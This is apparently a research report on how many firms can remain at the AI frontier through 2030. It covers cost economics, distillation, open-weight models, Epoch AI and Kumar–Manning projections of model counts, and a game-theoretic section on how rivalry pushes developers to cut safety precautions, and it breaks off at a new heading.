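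The model also assumes that firms don't start a price war. INET compared the market in 2024 to textbook price competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer. At that price, no firm recovers any of its fixed costs, and the market may support fewer firms than the formula predicts. Differences between products have the opposite effect, because a firm can charge more to customers who prefer its product.

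S may also stay small even if AI is very useful. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* looked at six industries with high capital costs, including railways, electricity and telecoms, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. If the same happens to AI developers, their customers will get most of the benefit and fewer developers will cover their costs.

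### When firms raise the fixed cost themselves

The formula treats F as given, but AI developers choose how much to spend on training. The economist John Sutton analysed this situation in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries, the technology fixes the cost of entry, for example at the price of one efficient factory, so a larger market has room for more firms. In others, firms compete by spending more on research or advertising. When such a market grows, winning customers becomes more valuable, so firms spend more to win them, and F rises with S.

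If competition always pushes each firm's fixed cost, F, up to a thirtieth of total customer spending, S, the market supports five firms whether S is $300 billion or $3 trillion. If F rises to a tenth of S, the market supports three. Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, as with salt and sugar, larger markets tended to be less concentrated. Where they advertised heavily, a few firms could dominate even very large markets.

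Sutton's argument applies to AI if a developer that spends more can win customers from all its rivals at once. tmychow thinks it can, because more compute tends to improve a model at everything and business customers switch quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, the typical model stayed among the five most used for only three weeks. In the same data from early 2025, different models led in programming, translation and finance, which suggests there was some room for specialists. But a specialist can stay in business without having much chance of building AGI.

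Chipmaking shows how few companies can remain at the frontier as costs rise. According to tmychow, the cost of a leading chip plant has risen about a thousandfold since the early 1970s. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers made the 130-nanometre generation of chips. By 2020, only three could make the 7-nanometre generation, and tmychow now puts only TSMC, a Taiwanese company, at the frontier. The number fell even though demand for chips grew enormously over the same period.

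### How firms survive without covering their costs

√(S/F) is the number of firms that can cover their costs in the long run, but many more can operate for several years. Anthropic lost money for most of its existence and still became a leader, because investors expected it to earn more later. They may well be willing to wait as long for some of its rivals.

Suppliers can profit by helping developers stay in business. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's plans for new computing capacity. Much of it was arranged before the company's revenue surged in 2026. The largest part is a $34.5 billion loan to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips sell, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic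 stops paying.

Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unguaranteed debt pays 8.5%. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. But investors lent $4.5 billion without any guarantee. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the leaders in the near term. The case is weaker evidence about smaller firms, which may not have a supplier willing to guarantee their debt.

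Parent companies can also cover years of losses, as Google and Meta can with their advertising profits, but only up to a point. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. By late October, investors had cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, and doubts about debt-funded AI spending had contributed to a fall in global share prices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*. If investors lose patience, several developers could run short of money at once.

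A government may fund a developer that never makes a profit, for national security or prestige. But it has to keep paying for larger training runs, or its developer will fall behind, as Abu Dhabi's did. China could keep paying for much longer than Abu Dhabi, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the country is giving more weight to AGI.

### Open-weight models

A firm that can't afford to train a leading model can download a good one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The difference was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch estimated an average lag of around three months, so the gap may have widened a little, but the change is too small to conclude much from.

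The lag depends on what the tests measure. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released an open model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Both could be true, since a model can match the leaders on popular benchmarks and still be months behind in cyber skills. The AI newsletter Interconnects questions whether open models are closer than ever, and predicts that they will remain in "perpetual catch-up" while closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

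Open models also depend on developers continuing to pay for training and give the models away. Meta championed open models in 2024 and then moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. If the best open developers stopped releasing their models, firms that build on them would have to pay for their own training or fall behind.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. A follower can use it to train a model to answer like a leader's, for much less money than it would take to discover how to produce such answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model.

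Epoch AI compared R1 with smaller models distilled from it. On a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, R1 got 79.8% right, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters got 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion got 28.9%. Distilled models can therefore come close to the original, but not if they are very small. They may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, and followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to match the leaders' reasoning.

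Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower reach nearly the same broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. That saving is probably smaller than the gap in spending, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Leaders can try to block large-scale distillation, but the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, expects that blocking would make distillation slower and more expensive without ending it.

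### Cheaper capability and rented compute

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls over time. Followers can use better chips and published methods, and they know from the leaders' results which approaches work. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train, while Epoch AI's very rough guess for o1, the OpenAI model it followed, is ten times as much compute. Using a model gets cheaper too. OpenAI cut the price of its models' output by 92% in the year and a half after GPT-4's release, and Epoch found that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

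However, the leaders benefit from most of these savings too. If a new method lets everyone train ten times more efficiently, a firm with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Followers gain ground only from savings the leader can't use, the clearest being that they don't have to make the discoveries first.

A new firm can rent computing power instead of building a data centre, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they started. Renting works less well when chips are scarce, because a newcomer has to bid against companies that earn far more from each chip.

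### Catching up and racing

Most of these methods help a firm reach a level that the leaders have already passed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two measures of the gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The lags of four or seven months in most reports are backward-looking.

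Suppose a leader's score rises by two points a month and a follower is eight points behind. The backward-looking gap is four months, meaning the follower is where the leader was four months ago. If the follower improves by only one point a month, it will need eight months to reach the leader's current score, and by then the leader will be 16 points ahead. A follower that matches the leader's pace stays eight points behind. To take the lead, it has to improve faster than the leader for some time, which copying alone can't achieve.

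A company that wants a cheap assistant for routine work can use last year's best models, and a government worried about dangerous capabilities has to expect many firms to develop them. But a firm trying to build AGI first has to spend nearly as much as the leaders, unless it finds a much better method.

### What could widen the gap

AI systems now do some of the work of building AI, and the leading companies have the best ones. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, by the company's own count. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, which may be a poor guide to how much it speeds up their progress. In April 2026 Epoch described the gains in research speed as perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing", and expected that to change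 within a few years. If it does, a leader could pull ahead even of a rival with the same number of chips.

Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves, which prevents followers from distilling them. Published estimates of how far followers lag may be too low because they leave out these models. But Patel points out that a company selling only its older models faces closer competition and earns less from each megawatt, which makes it harder to outbid others for compute. In August 2026, when OpenAI was holding back its Astra model, he thought safety concerns were already slowing the American leaders more than their Chinese competitors.

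### Three to five firms, or a crowd

The case that the field will settle at about three to five firms rests mostly on cost. The leading companies are tripling or quadrupling their spending on compute each year, and a few companies own most of the chips. Sutton's theory offers a reason why a growing market may not make room for more firms, and chipmaking is a precedent. tmychow expects most investments in frontier developers to become worthless if scaling continues to work. Under Patel's more extreme forecast, two companies would hold most of the world's compute.

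More than one firm could still survive. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, argues that AI is not an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. It describes the current industry as highly innovative despite having only a few firms. Google, Meta and Microsoft also have reasons to avoid depending on a competitor's model, and may keep paying for their own even if they are behind.

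Those who expect many firms can point out that people have predicted consolidation before. In a leaked 2023 memo, the French developer Mistral claimed that an oligopoly was taking shape. But by October 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular benchmarks, according to INET, and open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders since then. Investors, suppliers and governments have all been willing to fund developers that lose money, and their funding can keep a firm alive until 2030 even if they are wrong about its prospects.

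The two sides are largely counting different firms. The 14 companies had surpassed a model that was 19 months old, and most of them were not competing to train the best model. A handful of firms will probably be able to afford the largest training runs in 2030, with many more following some months behind.

How many firms stay in the race depends on whether their revenue keeps up with their costs. So far, at least Anthropic's has. Its revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, down from about 145% the quarter before. At the slower rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, growing about as fast as the company's spending on compute. But some of that growth may have come at the expense of rivals, who also need revenue to pay for their next models.

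If progress slowed and larger training runs stopped producing much better models, the leaders would have less reason to keep raising F, and followers could close the gap with distillation and open models. tmychow thinks developers might then settle into separate niches, or that open models would turn the whole business into a commodity. Many more firms could be near the frontier in that case, though the frontier might also be further from AGI than most of them had hoped.

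## Projections of the number of models and firms to 2030

The cost of training suggests that only a handful of firms will be able to afford the largest runs in 2030. In spring 2025, two research groups published projections of the number of AI models. A few other forecasts count labs directly, but they come from a few dozen volunteers. The projections of models use much more data, and with some assumptions they also give a rough number of firms.

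### How Epoch AI's model works

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will have used more than a given amount of training compute. It first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from the cost of the computing cluster, the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the length of the run.

This method gives roughly the right answer for early 2025. The largest clusters then cost about $3 billion, and an Nvidia H100 chip cost $24,000–48,000, including its share of servers and networking. At $36,000 each, $3 billion buys about 83,000 chips. Each chip can do roughly 1e15 operations per second, but training typically achieves only 20–60% of that. At 40%, the cluster does 3.3e19 operations per second, or about 2.9e26 over a 100-day run. Epoch estimates that training Grok 3, the largest model at the time, took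 4.6e26 FLOP.

For later years, Epoch assumes that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year and that training runs get about 13% longer each year at first. Most of the growth comes from investment.

Epoch next estimates how large the other models will be. It compared the compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 with that of the largest runs at the time. In most years a few models were close to the largest and many were far smaller. Epoch assumes this pattern will continue, but adjusts it so that a chosen number of models each year are near-frontier, meaning they use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The number of near-frontier models is therefore an assumption of the projection.

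Epoch then needs the total number of notable models per year, which has grown by about 18% annually since 2010. If the total for a year is 100, the program draws 100 model sizes at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold. Adding up the yearly counts gives a cumulative count, and repeating the process with different values for the uncertain inputs gives a range.

### Three scenarios for 2030

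Epoch ran the model for three scenarios. The last column is cumulative, while the two before it are yearly.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Near-frontier models a year | Notable models a year | Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | 528 |

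In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters they are already building, but investment then levels off and only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs. In the median scenario, past trends continue. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and they fund many developers at once.

Epoch checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all this training. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, roughly half of what Epoch expects all AI to use by then. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts. That matches the highest published estimate of total demand that Epoch found, so nearly all of that power would have to go to training. The hardware would cost up to $13 trillion. Epoch calls this scenario plausible but unlikely, so 56 near-frontier models a year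 is best read as an upper limit.

The median scenario looks affordable. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that if AI developers' revenue keeps growing as it has recently, it would match investments of more than $100 billion in frontier training in 2030.

The near-frontier figures are the most useful in the table for estimating the number of serious rivals, but they are also the least certain. Three is the median number in past years. Eleven comes from extending growth of 11% a year, though Epoch says the historical trend is weak. Fifty-six assumes that near-frontier models stay at 18% of all notable models, a share Epoch chose mainly to match an optimistic forecast by its own staff.

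### Kumar and Manning's projection

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI start from the total amount of compute and work down to individual models. They assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it goes to training, with the rest going to other uses, such as serving customers.

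They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. The main input at this stage is the share that goes to the largest model. For example, if developers use 1e28 FLOP for training in a year and the largest model takes 20% of it, that model uses 2e27 FLOP and smaller models use the other 8e27.

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projects a median of 165 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Above 1e26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. But the number of new models each year within one order of magnitude of the largest training run hardly changes, with a median of 14 to 16 from 2025 to 2028.

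### Why one count soars and the other barely moves

Suppose that developers release 100 models every year and that the largest training run grows tenfold each year, starting at 1e27 FLOP. Suppose also that ten of each year's models use at least a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, 20 use between a hundredth and a tenth, 30 use between a thousandth and a hundredth, and the other 40 use less.

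| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New near-frontier models | New models above 1e26 FLOP | Total above 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e27 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1e28 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 1e29 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

In the first year, only near-frontier models exceed 1e26 FLOP. By the third year, a model needs only a thousandth of the largest run's compute to pass that threshold, and 60 of the 100 new models do. The total also includes every model from earlier years. It grows tenfold in two years, even though developers release no more models than before and the number near the frontier stays at ten.

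The largest run has actually grown more slowly than this. Epoch's median scenario extends a trend of 4.6-fold growth a year, at which a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. The effect is the same, but slower. In Epoch's projection, 1e26 FLOP is the frontier in 2025 and about average for a notable model in 2030.

So a forecast of hundreds of models above 1e26 FLOP is compatible with very few firms competing to build the best one. But the forecast number of models near the frontier stays steady partly because both papers assume that model sizes will be spread around the largest run much as they were in the past. That pattern could change if a few companies come to own most of the chips.

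### Why the two papers differ

Epoch's median projection is about 80 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 137 at the end of 2028, which is well above Kumar and Manning's 81 but still inside their 90% interval.

Near the frontier the disagreement is reversed, and Epoch's count is the lower one. If it grows by 11% a year to reach 11 in 2030, it would be about six or seven in 2025 and nine in 2028. Kumar and Manning's count stays between 14 and 16 throughout. This disagreement affects the estimate of how many rivals are near the frontier more than the other one does.

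Growth rates explain little of the difference between the projections. Epoch's 4.6-fold trend is faster than Kumar and Manning's 4.1-fold, but going from a $3 billion cluster at the start of 2025 to a $200 billion one in 2030 requires investment to grow only about 2.3-fold a year. Under Epoch's assumptions about chips and the length of runs, training compute would then grow about 3.4-fold a year.

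The treatment of smaller models is probably a better explanation. Epoch assumes the number of notable models will keep rising, then assigns each one a size. It doesn't limit the total compute they use, apart from the check on electricity. Kumar and Manning fit every model into a limited amount of compute, so a year with many very large models leaves less for others.

### From models to firms

Dividing the number of near-frontier models released per year by the number each firm releases per year gives the number of firms. Neither paper does this calculation, which we used for the last two columns below.

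| Projection | Near-frontier models a year | Firms, at one model each | Firms, at two models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative (2030) | 3 | 3 | about 2 |
| Epoch AI, median (2030) | 11 | 11 | 5–6 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive (2030) | 56 | 56 | 28 |
| Kumar and Manning (2025–2028) | 14–16 | 14–16 | 7–8 |

Two models a year seems closer to what leading firms do. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models from 12 developers, each estimated at 1e25 FLOP or more. Five models from the first half of 2025 have estimates above a tenth of Grok 3's compute: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. They came from four developers in about six months, a rate of 2.5 models per developer per year. Some recent OpenAI and Google models might also qualify, but Epoch gives no compute figures for them.

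Five models are a small sample, but the forecast of six frontier labs at the end of 2025 provides another check on the number of models per lab. Six labs would average about 2.5 models each if they produced the 14 to 16 near-frontier models that Kumar and Manning project for that year, or about one each if they produced the six or seven implied by Epoch's trend.

The total number of models a firm releases is a poor guide to this ratio. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of a yearly Stanford University report, says that OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Most of these were probably well below the frontier in training compute, because a model can be notable for wide use or for setting a record on some task.

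Some firms release fewer than one near-frontier model a year. A firm that does one very large training run every two years adds only half a model to the yearly count, but its rivals would still have to take it seriously. Dividing the yearly count by one or two models per firm undercounts firms like this, so the true number of firms could be somewhat higher.

### What the scenarios would require of each firm

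Investment figures offer another check on these numbers. A firm needs roughly a tenth of the leader's hardware to train a model with a tenth of the compute in the same time. In Epoch's aggressive scenario, that means a cluster worth about $100 billion, so 28 firms would need to spend $2.8 trillion between them. The companies with the most data centres planned nearly $700 billion of total capital spending in 2026, so it seems unlikely that 28 firms could raise enough money.

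In the median scenario, a near-frontier firm needs a cluster worth about $20 billion. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could pay for one themselves, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could probably raise the money or rent the computing power. One or two Chinese companies might also manage it if they could get the chips. This gives five to nine firms, which is closer to the result of dividing by two than of dividing by one.

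The conservative scenario's two or three firms are a possible result of a slowdown in investment, but not an obvious one. If the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, a firm needs only about $3 billion of hardware to come within a factor of ten, and Safe Superintelligence has already raised more than twice that. A world in which investment levels off might therefore have more near-frontier firms than the median scenario, unless investors stopped funding everyone except the leaders. Epoch acknowledges that low investment and high concentration don't necessarily go together, and says it combined them to get the lowest plausible count of models.

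### A ceiling from the largest model's share

Kumar and Manning point out that the largest model's share of training compute limits how many developers can work at the same scale. If the largest model uses 50% of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train a model of that size. If it uses 5%, at most twenty can. In Epoch's median scenario, all training combined uses about five times as much compute as the largest run, so the largest model's share is about 20% and at most five developers can train at that scale.

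This ceiling applies only to developers that match the leader. Far more can come within a factor of ten. If the largest model takes 50% of the compute, only two developers could train a model that size. But a near-frontier model needs only 5%, so the remaining half is enough for ten of them, or eleven including the largest. If the largest model takes 20%, the limit is 41.

The actual numbers will probably be well below these limits, since much of the compute goes to models further from the frontier. But the limits show that a firm can be one of only two or three at the very top and still have many rivals close enough to worry about.

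### Forecasts of the number of labs

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have estimated the number of labs directly. In September 2025, 52 forecasters on dschwarz and will_aldred's question about China estimated that there would be 5.56 frontier labs at the end of that year, with a range of 4.2 to 7.7. By November, the estimate on the question from dschwarz and colleagues had risen to six.

On a separate Metaculus question, forecasters estimate how many new labs will, before 2030, become leading labs within two years of their founding. In one reading from early November 2025, 24 forecasters gave a 48.9% chance that the number would be zero or one. In another from the same week, 33 forecasters gave a 40.8% chance, so a few people can evidently move this forecast a lot.

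The latest figures, from June 2026, appear among the related questions in Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*. The 41 people who had made predictions by then collectively gave a 49.8% chance of at most one new lab, 32.9% of two or three, about 12% of four or five, and about 5% of more than five.

The midpoints of the ranges average about two new labs. That is low given how many neolabs investors have funded, but the two-year limit excludes labs that start slowly. Safe Superintelligence turned two in June 2026 without any publicly known training run, so it probably can't count even if it trains a leading model in 2028. The forecast is therefore an estimate of how many new labs will rise as quickly as xAI did.

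Neither question covers the number of labs in 2030. Adding two fast entrants to the six labs expected at the end of 2025 gives eight, minus any that fall behind. Some probably will, as others have since 2022.

One knowledgeable outsider expected even fewer. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* (2025), a forum post, counted five companies that were trying to build AGI and had enough computing power for frontier training: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It called the compute barrier "increasingly insurmountable" for companies that didn't already have impressive AI achievements. The five it counted are the same five that had probably passed 1e26 FLOP by December 2026.

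### How the projections have held up

Epoch AI tested its approach on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above each of four high thresholds in 2024 and was off by five models on average. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. Errors of this size matter little for a projection of 235 models, but they are large compared with the number near the frontier, which may be about ten.

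The projection was for about ten models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Epoch's mid-2025 list had only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and its figure for Opus 4 was speculative. Grok 4 became the third that July. The true number is certainly higher by now, because the leading developers have released many models since. If five developers have each released six models of that size in two years, the projection of 30 is about right, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they have.

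The size of the largest run has the same problem. If it had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok 3, it would have reached about 5e27 FLOP by September 2026. But that month Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Either somebody has trained a much larger model without disclosing it, or growth has slowed. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the company could have done a larger run. But it may have preferred to use the compute for experiments and for serving customers.

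Epoch's assumption about the total number of models has been close so far. Epoch extrapolated to 88 notable models in 2025, including those with unknown compute, and the national totals that Data Party THU reports from Stanford's survey add up to 89. The match may be partly luck, because OpenAI's 19 models probably include some that would count as versions of the same model in Epoch's projection.

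Spending has also kept pace. By November 2026, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover all their computing, including the chips that serve customers, so spending on the largest training runs may have grown more slowly.

Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 4.1-fold a year looks harder to sustain. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over four years, that rate would multiply compute by 39, while Kumar and Manning's would multiply it by 283. The leaders can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share, but the five largest users already had about 38% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 4.1-fold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all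 of it by the end of 2027.

The largest training runs will probably grow more slowly in the last years of the decade. Fewer models would then pass 1e26 FLOP than the papers project. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run might not fall, though, because other firms can keep up more easily when the largest run grows slowly.

### Undisclosed compute

These checks are becoming harder because developers publish less. Industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the most capable ones the least transparent. Developers did not disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of the systems that used the most resources. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that these include systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

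When a developer doesn't publish enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores, based on how scores rise with compute among models whose compute is known. Where it could check these estimates, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5e25 FLOP and the true figure was 7.9e24, so the estimate wrongly put the model above the 1e25 threshold.

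Epoch considers its compute estimates precise for nine of the 33 models on its list and speculative for ten. Another 22 models were probably trained with less than 1e25 FLOP, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they were above that threshold. If all 22 were, the count would be 55.

Errors in estimating the largest run matter even more when the count includes only firms within a factor of ten of it. Suppose the largest run in 2030 is 1e29 FLOP but outsiders believe it is 3e28. They would count every firm above 3e27, when the correct threshold is 1e28, and so would include several firms that have fallen behind.

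### Reinforcement learning and inference

Both projections also assume that one large training run produces one model. This assumption is becoming less accurate as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. Epoch's projection doesn't count later training separately. DeepSeek's R1 started from V3, for example, so the two count as one model.

Suppose a firm trains a base model with 1e26 FLOP and releases it, then makes three successors from it, each with another 1e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Under Epoch's rule, all four count as one model. European guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original compute, so they would count as four. The choice of rule alone could therefore double or triple the number of models per firm.

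Counts based on new training runs also miss firms that start from a downloaded open model, and some of those could become serious competitors.

Inference, or running a model after training, is also taking more compute. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, so two firms with equal training runs may have quite different products. Epoch AI said in 2025 that it was unclear how this would affect the growth of training. Hardware has since shifted toward inference too. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch.

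If firms use the extra capacity for inference and stop increasing the size of their largest training runs, more followers will come within a factor of ten of the leaders' training compute. Their systems may still be far less capable, because the leaders can run more copies for longer.

### How many firms in 2030

No single forecast covers every way of counting, so the ranges below are judgements based on the projections, on who can pay, and on the assumption that no government forces developers to merge or stop.

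| Rule | Latest count | Range for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model above 1e26 FLOP | probably 5 (December 2026) | 15–40 |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | about 5 (mid-2025) | 3–8 |
| Within two orders of magnitude, in the last two years | at least 12 (mid-2025) | 8–20 |
| Best model close to the best anywhere | 2–3 (December 2026) | 2–5 |
| Says it aims at AGI and has serious funding | at least 14 (December 2026) | 10–30 |

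The fixed threshold has the highest range because passing it will be cheap. Reaching 1e26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100 chips running for a year. At Epoch's early-2025 prices, that costs roughly $70 million if a chip lasts four years, not counting electricity and buildings. With computing per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, the cost falls to about $20 million by 2030. Nearly every developer and well-funded neolab in the field today could afford that, though some will have closed or stopped training their own models by then.

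The range of three to eight firms within one order of magnitude comes from Epoch's median and Kumar and Manning's figures, assuming about two models per firm. The lower end allows for rising costs. Eleven or more firms are possible if investment levels off and followers catch up. Fewer than three would probably require the leaders to buy up most of the world's compute, or one leader to speed up its own research so much that money no longer helped the others.

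The range for two orders of magnitude starts from the 12 developers on Epoch's mid-2025 list, each of which had trained a model with at least a fiftieth of Grok 3's compute. If their number grew by 11% a year, Epoch's trend for near-frontier models, there would be about 20 by 2030. The range goes down to eight because several have already dropped out, as Inflection did, or may do so.

There is no comparable projection for capability. Only two or three developers have been near the top in 2026, and xAI did not stay there despite its record training run. The estimate of two to five for 2030 modestly widens the present range. Stated aims are even harder to predict, because they depend on what investors want to hear. If investors stopped funding neolabs, the number of firms that say they aim to build AGI could fall below ten within a year or two.

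## How the number of rivals changes the incentive to cut safety

Whether three or eight firms are near the frontier in 2030 matters partly because rivalry can make each of them less careful. A developer that spends three months testing a model before release gives its rivals three months to get ahead. Skipping the tests improves its chance of finishing first but also makes it more likely to release something dangerous. In most mathematical models of this choice, firms take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the firms know about each other and how much they mind losing.

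### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes the best-known of these models. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

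The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the less a team gains by cutting safety. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution gains a team only a tenth of the range between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own.

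Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for three cases that differ in what the teams know.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A developer could be this uncertain even if it knew exactly how many chips and researchers it had, because it might not know how hard AGI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

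If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, this helps only if its score was less than ε behind the best rival's. Since its capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, the chance of that is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ.

Cutting safety hurts the team in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. In those cases, the probability that its AI causes a disaster rises by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

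In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en. When µ is en or more, every team takes full precautions and the risk is 0.

In this derivation, extra rivals strengthen the incentive to cut corners by reducing what a team has to lose from an unsafe AI, not by increasing the reward. A team with one rival would have won half the time, so it has a lot to lose, while a team with nine rivals would probably have lost anyway. The risk depends only on the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so ten teams with an enmity of 0.25 face the same risk as five teams with an enmity of 0.5.

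### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win, so it bears most of the risk from its recklessness and is careful. A weak team is less careful because it would probably lose anyway. With t = en − e + 1, a team with capability x chooses safety level s = x/t, or full safety if x is at least t. The most capable team still always wins. Averaging over its possible capabilities gives a disaster risk of 1 − nµ/((n + 1)t) if µ is less than t, and tⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

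In the public-information case, every team knows every team's capability, and only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e. Averaged over the possible leads, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is less than e. When µ is larger, the risk is higher than this formula gives by (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

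The table below applies these formulas with µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

| Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 8 | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 20 | 90% | 91% | 90% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The rate at which the risk rises is more informative. With public information, going from two teams to five adds about 26 percentage points, or nearly nine per extra team, while going from 10 to 20 adds less than one point per team. A team with no rivals would take full precautions, so the largest single increase comes with the first rival, whether information is private or public.

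In the likely range of three to eight near-frontier firms in 2030, each additional firm changes the incentive to cut safety more than it would at higher numbers. The dozens of neolabs that merely say they want to build AGI would make much less difference, even if they were as capable as the leaders.

### When more rivals reduce the risk

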